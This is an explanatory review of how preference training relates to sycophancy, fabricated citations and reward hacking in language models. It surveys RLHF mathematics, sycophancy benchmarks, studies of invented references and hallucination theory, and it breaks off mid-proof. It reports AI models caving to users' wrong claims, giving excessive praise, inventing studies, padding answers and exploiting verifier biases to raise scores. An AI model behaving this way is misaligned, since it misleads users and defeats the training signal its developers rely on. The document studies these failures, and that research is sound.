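# Sycophancy, fabrication and reward hacking in preference-trained language models: definitions, relations and evidence

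## Preference training and the three failures

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs that compute which words are likely to follow a given text. Developers turn them into assistants through further training, much of which pushes the model towards responses that people, or other AI models acting as judges, prefer. This preference training makes assistants more useful, but assistants trained this way also show three well-known failures. Sycophancy is favouring the user's stated views or self-image over what the model would otherwise say, or over what the facts warrant. Fabrication is confident, specific content for which the model has no adequate basis, such as a reference to a nonexistent paper. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the training score but does not improve, or even damages, the quality the developers meant the score to measure.

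A single bad answer can be an example of sycophancy, fabrication and reward hacking at once, and some researchers treat the three as one failure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies both sycophancy and fabricated reasoning as reward hacking. Whether this classification is right depends partly on how preference training works.

### From text prediction to an assistant

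The first and largest stage of training teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, continues with George W. Bush, then adds text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model (one also trained as an assistant), names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

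OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the standard recipe for getting from one to the other. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The labellers wrote the responses they wanted to see for about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to predict these demonstrations just as it had learned to predict other text. For 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine model responses. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, and the team used such pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, the assistant generated responses to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and reinforcement learning shifted it towards responses with high numbers.

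The step from rankings to numbers uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice. For a prompt x and two responses A and B, it gives the probability that a labeller prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

where r is the score of a response. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes nothing. The score has no level above which a response counts as true. If every candidate answer contains an invented reference, one of them still comes out on top.

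Reinforcement learning then looks for the model that maximises

average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here y is a response, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model at the start of this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the response probabilities of the two models have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to its training data, and without a penalty the assistant may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The ideal solution has a simple form:

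π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Preference training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. If β is 0.5, a response that scores one point higher than another becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to it as it was before training. In this idealised picture, training reweights what the starting model could already produce, so a reward can make an invented reference or agreement with a mistaken user common only if the starting model already gives it some probability.

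Developers also use several related methods. Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of N sampled responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses it alongside reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the compared pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In training on automatically checked tasks, a program provides the reward, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Lambert describes modern post-training as combining demonstrations, preference training and checked tasks.

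### Proxy reward and true objective

Training raises the proxy reward, a score meant to stand for the true objective. The true objective is the mixture of usefulness, truth and safety that the developers wanted, and nobody can compute it directly. Wang and colleagues call the proxy misspecified whenever it ranks responses in a different order from the true objective. They write the gap as the difference between the proxy and true values of a single response. Since Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, it is safer to compare how the two rank responses to the same prompt.

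InstructGPT's training shows several ways a gap can open between labellers' judgements and what users or developers want. The labellers had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the customers meant. Any two of them agreed on about 73% of comparisons. They also put helpfulness first when judging training data, but Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the team really cared about. InstructGPT models were still more truthful than GPT-3, the base model they started from. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, they made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. Training on an imperfect proxy can therefore still improve a model, and a gap's existence does not show that it caused any particular failure.

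Automatic checkers also have gaps. A checker that evaluates only the final answer to a mathematical problem gives the same reward to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with an invented derivation.

### Three different comparisons

The three failures are defined by different relations. Sycophancy concerns the output's relation to the user, specifically whether the answer would have been different if the user had expressed another view or none. Fabrication concerns the output's relation to the model's evidence, which consists of what the model retains from training, the documents in its context and the results of any tools. Reward hacking concerns the output's relation to the training signal, specifically whether output of this kind earned a high score while failing the true objective.

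Each failure can occur without the others. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that assistants commented more positively on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions when the user claimed to have written or to like them. This sycophancy need not involve any invented facts. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models passages from biomedical papers with one reference removed and asked for the missing reference. The user expressed no opinion for the models to flatter, but 55.4% of the responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. Among the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Wang and colleagues identify padding as the most common form of reward hacking. Reward models tend to score long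 answers highly, so training produces longer answers, whether or not the extra text is false or flattering.

Sycophancy and reward hacking also require different evidence. An evaluator can show sycophancy by comparing two conversations, one with the user's opinion and one without. Reward hacking is a claim about training, and conversations don't contain the reward that shaped the model. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of AI risks, lists sycophancy as a subtype of reward hacking, with signs such as reversing a correct statement after the user objects. An evaluator can observe that reversal, but the taxonomy classifies it as reward hacking by definition.

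### The invented study

Suppose a user believes that a certain drug cures migraine and asks for the study that proves it. The assistant replies with a title, four authors, a journal and a year for a study that does not exist.

One explanation is sycophancy, in which case the model would have said it knew of no such study if the user had not sounded convinced that it existed. Researchers can test this by removing the stated belief and comparing the answers. Sharma and colleagues did this with factual questions and found that adding a weakly held wrong opinion to the prompt lowered accuracy by up to 27%, depending on the model. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* used the same design and also found higher error rates when the prompt included a wrong belief, such as a question about the capital of France followed by the remark that the user thinks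 it is London.

The migraine request both expresses a belief and asks for a citation, and asking for a citation can itself affect how often models fabricate one. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found no formal citations in 3,030 responses from ten models to questions that did not ask for any. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to open models at successive stages of training, with and without a request for at least two academic citations. The request raised the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation from 34% to 74% in post-trained models, but lowered it from 9% to under 1% in base models. For a fair comparison, the neutral version of the migraine question must therefore still ask for a study ("Has any trial tested this drug against migraine? Please cite it."). Otherwise the researcher may attribute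 a drop in fabrication to removing the belief when it came from removing the request.

The fabrication explanation does not depend on what the user believes. Training has taught the model what a reference looks like, and when it has no specific study to draw on, it fills in plausible names. This can be tested by asking a neutral question many times and checking whether the details stay the same. When Naser repeated each prompt three times, 28.6% of the citations that appeared only once matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked models who had written the papers they had just cited. For one title, "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the answers included Mark Braverman and three colleagues in one session and Ran Gelles, Ankur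 Moitra and Amit Sahai in another. The method is not foolproof, since about one in nine of the recurring citations in Naser's data had no confirmed match.

Shifting details suggest that the model had no basis for its answer, but they do not explain why it answered instead of declining. Declining was possible in the biomedical experiment, where Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%. However, 24 of the 26 models declined in fewer than 3% of responses.

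Reward hacking would explain why models answer so readily. If graders preferred answers that looked well sourced and did not look the sources up, an invented study scored as well as a real one, and better than an admission of ignorance. Naboulsi offers some support for this. A simple preference model trained only on surface features of citations, not on whether the cited works exist, favoured the output of post-trained models 86% of the time, chiefly because it contained more citations. But fabrication rose steeply between the base model and the demonstration stage, then levelled off, so most of the rise came before preference training began. That is harder for reward hacking to explain. Demonstrations written by earlier, preference-trained models might have passed on the habit. Instruction-following would also produce the pattern, since a model that has learned to comply will supply citations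 on request. Base models often ignored the request, so their low fabrication rates are less impressive than they look. Naboulsi's own verdict is "possibly, but not proven".

A stronger test changes what the grader checks during training. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, illustrates such a grader. It rewards citations that point to a retrieved source, and a second model judges whether the source supports the claim. *TruthRL* (2025) varied the reward for declining to answer. A penalty for declining increased fabrication, a bonus led the model to decline too often, and a neutral value gave the best balance. Models can also exploit a grader that checks claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), replacing a yes-or-no factual check with a 0–10 rating from the same verifier led the model to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

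These experiments show that rewards can increase or decrease fabrication. They leave open whether an ordinary preference reward caused the fabrication originally, because a good enough grader might train away an error of any origin. One could test this in the migraine case by starting two training runs from the same model, with the same data, and letting only one grader look up the references. If invented studies became more common only in the run whose grader couldn't look up references, the reward would be the cause.

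The explanations are also compatible. The model may have no evidence to cite, past rewards may have made it more likely to invent a study than to decline, and the user's belief may lead it to invent one that reports a cure.

### Three senses of "the same failure"

The claim that sycophancy, fabrication and reward hacking are the same can mean three things, which the literature often runs together.

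Calling the three failures related may mean that they share a cause in training. Wang and colleagues use this sense when they describe sycophancy and unfaithful reasoning as different ways of exploiting one gap between proxy and objective. Evidence for a shared cause has to come from training experiments that change the reward, hold everything else fixed, and measure which failures change.

Alternatively, the failures may share a computation inside the model, so that the same internal features or circuits are involved when it gives in to a user and when it invents a reference. A common cause does not guarantee this, because one careless grader could reinforce two separate habits. Conversely, both failures could rely on a single mechanism for producing plausible text that the model learned from ordinary text before any reward was applied.

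The weakest sense in which the three failures are related is that they produce similar text. An invented study reads the same whether the model was agreeing with the user or lacked information. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) found that wording may reveal little about the underlying mechanism even within sycophancy. It compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, while the model's internal activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Part of that separation could come from differences between the prompts rather than the mechanisms, although the modes also relied on different attention circuitry.

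## What counts as sycophancy

In everyday English, a sycophant flatters powerful people for personal gain. Early writing on AI safety also defined sycophants by their motive. Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, compares training a powerful model to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. Some applicants are "Sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. The equivalent model single-mindedly pursues human approval. Cotra's examples go well beyond flattery and include a journalism model, rewarded for readership, that might invent outrageous stories and support them with fake video interviews. On this definition, fabrication is something a sycophant does. Because approval also earns the reward, such a model is hard to distinguish from one that hacks its reward.

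Applying Cotra's definition requires knowing a model's goal, but a model whose goal is to help can behave in training just like one whose goal is to win approval. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, found that recent research has largely set motives aside and treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output. Identifying that pattern requires a standard to compare the output with, and researchers have chosen different ones.

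### Agreement with a wrong answer

The first experiments tested whether models agreed with opinions that users had stated. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues (2022) used automatically generated test questions and found that larger models more often repeated the answer the user preferred. This kind of test requires users with different views but doesn't require a correct answer. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, described sycophancy as a preference for responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. They included changed answers, inflated feedback and mimicry, in which the assistant repeats a mistake from the user's prompt.

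To identify sycophancy, an evaluator needs both the correct answer and the answer the model gives when the prompt doesn't state the user's view. Without the second, the evaluator can't tell whether a model that repeats a user's error would have made it anyway. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used both and found that models that rejected plainly incorrect statements tended to accept them when the prompt said the user agreed with them.

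*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which covers 1.2 million trials with medical questions, uses a looser standard when the user's false claim appears in the opening message, counting any wrong answer that matches the claim as sycophantic. When the claim comes later, the trial counts only if the model's first answer was correct, which shows that the model gave up a correct answer. The looser standard can't rule out ignorance, except in trials where the researchers also put the correct answer in the system prompt. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) treats deference to a claim in the prompt and capitulation after an objection as two behaviours, and traces them to different stages of training.

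*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested how ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro respond when their answers to mathematical and medical questions are disputed. It calls a change from a correct to an incorrect answer regressive sycophancy, and the reverse progressive sycophancy. Together the two made up 58.19% of cases. Counting both as sycophancy is questionable, since users often want a model to correct a mistake when they object to it.

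The objections can also contain apparent evidence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a version of this protocol in which another model writes each objection, including a target answer and fabricated support for it. A model that adopts that answer may be deferring to the user, or the fabricated evidence may have misled it.

### Moving further than the evidence warrants

Even a bare opinion can be evidence, if the person holding it knows something. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate a reasonable response to such evidence from deference to the user. Their standard is Bayes' rule, which determines how much a probability should change in light of new evidence. They ask a model how likely an outcome X is, and how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if X were false. The rational estimate after seeing the evidence is then

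P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model estimates that a negotiation has a 50% chance of success and that a friendly remark is twice as likely in negotiations that succeed as in those that fail. After such a remark, its estimate of success should be about 67%. Every input comes from the model, so the method tests whether the model's estimates are consistent with each other and doesn't require a known correct answer. Atwell and colleagues could therefore apply it to moral and cultural judgements as well as forecasts.

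They then asked for the final estimate under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person predicting X, and with the user predicting X. Any shift beyond that in the third-person condition when the user is the source counts as sycophancy. For GPT-4o mini, the total shift was 0.398 in log odds, but 0.323 of that also appeared with the third person. Attributing the prediction to the user added 0.075, enough to move an estimate from 50% to about 52%. For Llama 3.2 1B, it added 1.163, enough to move it from 50% to about 76%. If they had only compared prompts with and without the user's opinion, they would have counted GPT-4o mini's whole shift as sycophancy.

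This control assumes that the user and the third person are equally credible. A user who took part in the negotiation might know more than a stranger, and it would then be reasonable to give the user's opinion some extra weight. The rational baseline is also imperfect, because its formula gives no weight to anyone's opinion and the models' estimates were inconsistent even before an opinion entered the prompt, with a typical error between 0.20 and 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sycophantic answer can still be an improvement, which Atwell and colleagues call being right for the wrong reason. When a model had moved too little in response to the evidence, the user's opinion usually brought it closer to the rational estimate.

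### Protecting the user's self-image

People who ask for advice often make no claim that anyone could check. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A response can preserve face by affirming the user or by avoiding a challenge. Their benchmark measures four behaviours:

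- validation of the user's feelings and perspective
- indirectness, meaning vague or hedged advice where clear guidance was possible
- framing, meaning acceptance of the user's assumptions
- moral sycophancy, meaning support for the user's side of a conflict, whichever side that is

Calling a behaviour excessive requires a standard. For the first three behaviours, Cheng and colleagues mostly use human replies to the same messages, and they score a model by subtracting the human rate of the behaviour from the model's rate. Across 11 models and 3,027 requests for advice, the models validated the user in 72% of responses, compared with 22% for people. They were indirect in 84%, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. The human replies were crowdsourced, and strangers on the internet may be blunter than a friend or counsellor, so some of the gap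 could be ordinary politeness. Cheng and colleagues leave open how much affirmation is ideal.

The moral test measures how often a model clears both parties to a conflict, so it needs no human rate for comparison. It uses 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had cleared every poster. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's point of view, and the models gave a one-word verdict on both versions. On average, they cleared both parties in 48% of pairs. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B.

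Cheng and colleagues interpret this as siding with whoever is asking, but a model that rarely blames anyone would produce the same result. Their tests of possible remedies partly separate the two explanations. When they rewrote the posts in the third person, the share of pairs in which the model cleared both parties changed little, from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 67% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. Validation of both sides in longer responses fell sharply, from 69% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 4% for Llama. The comforting language seems to depend on the user being a party to the conflict, while the verdicts may mostly reflect leniency.

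### Why SycEval and ELEPHANT rank Gemini differently

Fanous and colleagues found Gemini the most sycophantic of the three models they tested with SycEval, while Cheng and colleagues found it the least sycophantic of the 11 they tested with ELEPHANT. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to what the benchmarks measure. SycEval tests whether a model abandons checkable answers under pressure, and ELEPHANT tests how it treats people who want advice. Training a model to stick to facts under pressure does not necessarily make it flatter users less about their behaviour.

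Gemini's rankings in SycEval and ELEPHANT also differ for simpler reasons. Its sycophancy rate in SycEval was 62.47%, but 53.22 percentage points of that came from changing a wrong answer to a correct one. Only 9.25 points came from changing a correct answer to a wrong one, the lowest figure of the three models. If only these harmful changes count, Gemini ranks best in both studies. SycEval also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, while ELEPHANT tested Gemini 1.5 Flash.

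Gemini's good result on ELEPHANT partly reflects its readiness to find fault, which makes a model look less sycophantic on a test that counts only undeserved support. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used an earlier version of the benchmark to test eight models on posters whom the forum had blamed and posters it had cleared. In the one-word test, Gemini 1.5 Flash excused only 18% of the blamed posters, the lowest rate, but condemned 47% of the cleared ones, the highest rate. The ranking also does not describe newer versions. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic models on personal and workplace conflicts, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the least sycophantic.

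SycEval's results also depend heavily on the grader. *FIGS* (2026) repeated SycEval's protocol on 400 questions with GPT-5.6 Luna as the assistant. Grading the same answers, GPT-4o labelled 93 exchanges sycophantic and Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 40. Only 29 exchanges received the label from both. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that how often models gave in depended on whether the rebuttal named a particular answer and where the formatting instructions appeared, so these details can change which model looks more sycophantic.

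### Excessive praise

An assistant can reject a user's argument while calling it brilliant, or accept it without a compliment. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, therefore measure praise separately, using a framework called SyPr that compares the praise a user received with the praise the situation warranted. A judge model finds the sentences that praise the user, labels each as praise of the person, the process or the outcome, and rates its intensity from 0 to 1. The ratings for each type add up to the observed praise. For each type,

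warranted praise = α × σ(β₀ + β₁ × (V − E))

where V is the quality of the user's contribution and E is the ability expected of that user, both between 0 and 1. The function σ keeps the result within fixed limits, and the researchers fitted α, β₀ and β₁ to human judgements. Excess praise is observed praise minus warranted praise, or zero if the model gave less than was warranted. Enthusiasm about a simple sum may therefore suit a five-year-old and be excessive for an engineer.

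By the framework's measure, 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, compared with 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate also varied widely by subject. Claude praised excessively in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning and 0.3% of those about chemistry.

To check the scores, two members of the team labelled praise in 1,000 responses as warranted or excessive. On responses held back from the fitting, SyPr had a 91.9% chance of scoring a randomly chosen excessive response above a warranted one, compared with 70.0% for GPT-5.4 as a judge and 76.3% for earlier measures of social sycophancy. Part of this advantage may come from fitting the formula to the same two people's judgements. People can recognise excessive praise, but they differ on when praise becomes excessive. Two experienced schoolteachers, who saw only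 a definition of praise, agreed with the team's labels less closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.454 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### How researchers use the word

Ye and colleagues sorted the definitions and tests in the 70 papers they reviewed into a grid. One dimension is whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person. The other is whether it does so explicitly or implicitly, for example through tone, framing or omission. A paper can appear in several cells. Two team members classified the papers independently and agreed 88.3% of the time.

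| | Position: checkable claims | Position: opinions and values | Person: traits and abilities | Person: emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 papers | 30 papers | 12 papers | 11 papers |
| Implicit | 11 papers | 16 papers | 1 paper | 5 papers |

The largest cell contains the classic case, in which a model contradicts a correct answer to agree with the user's mistake. The cell with one paper covers behaviour such as lowering standards for a user who seems less able. Most of what researchers know about sycophancy therefore concerns open agreement with claims and opinions.

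The team also surveyed 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers included in the review. Of all 106, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, and 88.7% considered learning from human preferences its main cause. They also rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Abandoning a correct answer after pushback received the highest average rating.

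Explicitness made little difference for behaviour towards a user's position, where explicit forms averaged 1.13 and implicit forms 1.20. It made a large difference for behaviour towards the person, where explicit forms averaged 1.15 and implicit forms 0.14. Experts generally accept unwarranted praise as sycophancy, with a score of 1.74, but are undecided about language that conveys deference, which scored 0.21.

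Individual experts disagreed widely. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 means complete agreement, while the reliability of the group average was 0.960. Ye and colleagues interpret this contrast as a sign that the concept is fragmented. However, averaging 106 ratings produces a reliability near 0.96 even when individual reliability is this low, so the group figure adds little. The single-expert figure is more informative, although it also reflects differences in how generously experts used the rating scale.

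Companies and legislators have widened the concept further. Ye and colleagues recount that OpenAI's February 2025 guidelines on sycophancy focused on models changing their stance to agree with users. Two months later, the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that it described as overly flattering or agreeable. A California bill, SB 1119, defines excessive sycophancy by whether it is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Applying that definition requires evidence about users as well as model outputs.

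### Which forms involve a false statement

Only some of these behaviours require the model to say anything false. A regressive change of answer always does, because the model ends up giving a wrong answer, but a progressive change corrects an earlier error. A model can also support an opinion without making a checkable claim, or present one-sided evidence in which every sentence is accurate. "It's understandable that you feel upset" makes no specific claim about the world beyond the user's feelings.

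Some forms of sycophancy cannot be fabrication, because fabrication requires confident, specific content without an adequate basis. Hedged advice is neither confident nor specific, and reassurance, a deferential tone and silence about a user's mistake add no such content. These behaviours can still appear in the same response as a fabrication.

Capitulation on a factual question is less clear-cut. If a model abandons a correct answer it has just given, its new answer is false, but a lack of information does not explain the change. The model is fabricating when it invents a reason or a source for its new position. It can also do this when it defends a user's opinion, or even when it switches to a correct answer.

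Praise usually expresses an evaluation, but it can include factual claims. In one of Vennemeyer and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a user who had made a shallow moral argument that most people would not arrive at such an answer naturally. Nothing in the conversation supported this claim about most people.

Accepting a false premise overlaps most directly with fabrication. If a user asks for a study that does not exist, as in the migraine example, a model that accepts the premise has to invent one. But accepting a false premise is not always deference, since the model may be unable to tell that the premise is false.

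### Narrow and broad definitions

A narrow definition would restrict sycophancy to cases where a model abandons a correct answer for the user's wrong one. Experts most readily call this behaviour sycophantic, and evaluators can check it against a known answer. The definition also avoids treating kindness, tact or justified uncertainty as faults. The disagreement between SycEval's graders shows that even this definition does not guarantee reliable measurement, but evaluators at least know what a correct measurement would be. To measure broader forms of sycophancy, they must first decide how much comfort or praise a person should receive.

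The argument for a broad definition is that much sycophancy occurs when there is no reference answer to check the response against. Ye and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of about 38,000 conversations in which people sought personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. A test based on a narrow definition would miss most such cases, and a developer could pass it without fixing them. OpenAI reported training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, but Cheng and colleagues found that it accepted unsupported assumptions more often than any other model they tested.

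The choice of definition also affects how closely sycophancy appears to be related to fabrication. The two overlap more under a narrow definition, which counts only cases that end in a false answer, than under a broad one, which also counts praise, reassurance and vagueness that involve no invention. Researchers also cannot assume that a finding about one form of sycophancy applies to the others, because experiments on models' internal activations suggest that agreement and praise are separable.

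## What counts as fabrication and where it comes from

Most research on false output from language models uses the word "hallucination" loosely. Early work on translation and summarisation applied it to text that departed from a supplied source. Later papers extended it to factual errors, faulty reasoning and sometimes admissions of uncertainty. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of those papers' first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

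### Wrong, baseless and misreported answers

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a little-known chemist. The right answer is 4 May, and the model answers 3 May.

The model may have learned the wrong date, for example from an encyclopaedia that misprinted the birthday. Its answer is then false but has a basis in the training data. Researchers call this an imitative falsehood, and the usual examples are popular misconceptions repeated many times in the training text.

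Alternatively, the model may have no information about the date. Its answer is then a guess presented as fact, which is a fabrication even if the guess happens to be right. A count of wrong answers therefore includes some errors that are not fabrications and misses some fabrications that are correct by luck.

Finally, the model may internally represent the right date but give another one, perhaps because the user suggested 3 May. This is misreporting, the closest a model comes to lying, in the sense of asserting something that contradicts what it internally represents as true. Some capitulation to users and some false reports of work are misreporting. Showing that a model misreported requires evidence of what it represents. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which simple classifiers, reading a model's internal activations, predicted whether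 statements were true better than the model's own output probabilities did. But a classifier can pick up a signal that plays no part in producing the answer, so finding one does not by itself establish that the model lied.

"Confabulation" is a medical term for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. Two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal, define it for language models in nearly opposite ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define a confabulation as a claim that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model might name the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Kim and colleagues would call that error a "semantic illusion", because the model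 can produce the right answer. They reserve "confabulation" for confident errors that stay wrong under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try.

Kim and colleagues applied their test to factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had failed to answer correctly. When the instructions asked only for an answer, the models answered at least one variant of the question correctly in 62% of cases and were confidently wrong on every variant in 36%. When the instructions also allowed the models to say "I don't know", persistent confident errors fell to 4% and cases of expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because a question counts as uncertain if the model expresses doubt under any condition. Even so, the models expressed doubt about many of the questions behind their persistent errors once the instructions permitted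 it.

### Measuring arbitrariness with semantic entropy

A model with no basis for an answer often gives a different one each time. Semantic entropy measures this variation. Farquhar and colleagues sample several answers to a question, group the ones that mean the same thing, and calculate

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. The simplest version of the method estimates p(c) as the share of sampled answers in each group.

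Take ten answers to a question about the capital of France: five say "Paris", three say "It's Paris" and two say "France's capital Paris". All ten have the same meaning, so semantic entropy is zero. Now take ten answers about the chemist's birthday: five say 3 May, three say 15 June and two say 1 January. There are three meanings, and

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

Entropy calculated from the exact wording would be 1.03 for both questions, so it could not distinguish them. Ten different birthdays would give about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

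Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. It had a 79.0% chance of ranking a randomly chosen wrong answer as less certain than a randomly chosen correct one. The figure was 69.1% for entropy based on wording and 69.8% for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. Semantic entropy raises false alarms when it groups answers too finely. It flagged one correct answer because some samples gave the full date of a broadcaster's launch and others gave only the year.

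The method misses errors that a model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues list misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward. They regard these as separate mechanisms with similar symptoms. In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, Farquhar calls confident, systematic failures the most dangerous kind.

Some fabrications are consistent too. A model with no information about a person's birthday may give 1 January every time, and preference training can encourage this. Suppose a starting model assigns equal probability to ten dates, and the reward model happens to score one of them two points higher than the rest. With β at 0.5, the ideal solution to the training objective raises that date's share from 10% to 86%. Semantic entropy falls from 2.30 to 0.72, although the model has gained no information about the birthday.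 Low semantic entropy is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge in a post-trained model than in a base model.

### Why next-word prediction produces false facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that models trained only to predict text will state falsehoods even if every sentence they learn from is true. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to other facts, such as what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday.

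A good predictor of text has to allow for facts that it has not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method that originated with Alan Turing, indicates how much probability they deserve. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 out of 100 birthday statements in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthday statements should be new. A calibrated base model, one whose probabilities match the frequencies in its text, will therefore place about 20% of its probability on birthday statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. In outline,

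rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a more general result by comparing generation with classification. They published a revised version in *Nature* as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier on this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their theorem is

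generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability the training distribution gives to those same statements.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the model labels a false statement valid, it generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The same statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error. If the model labels true statements invalid, the training distribution places some probability on statements at or below the 1/|E| threshold. A calibrated model gives those statements the same total probability. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E|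 of that total, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest.

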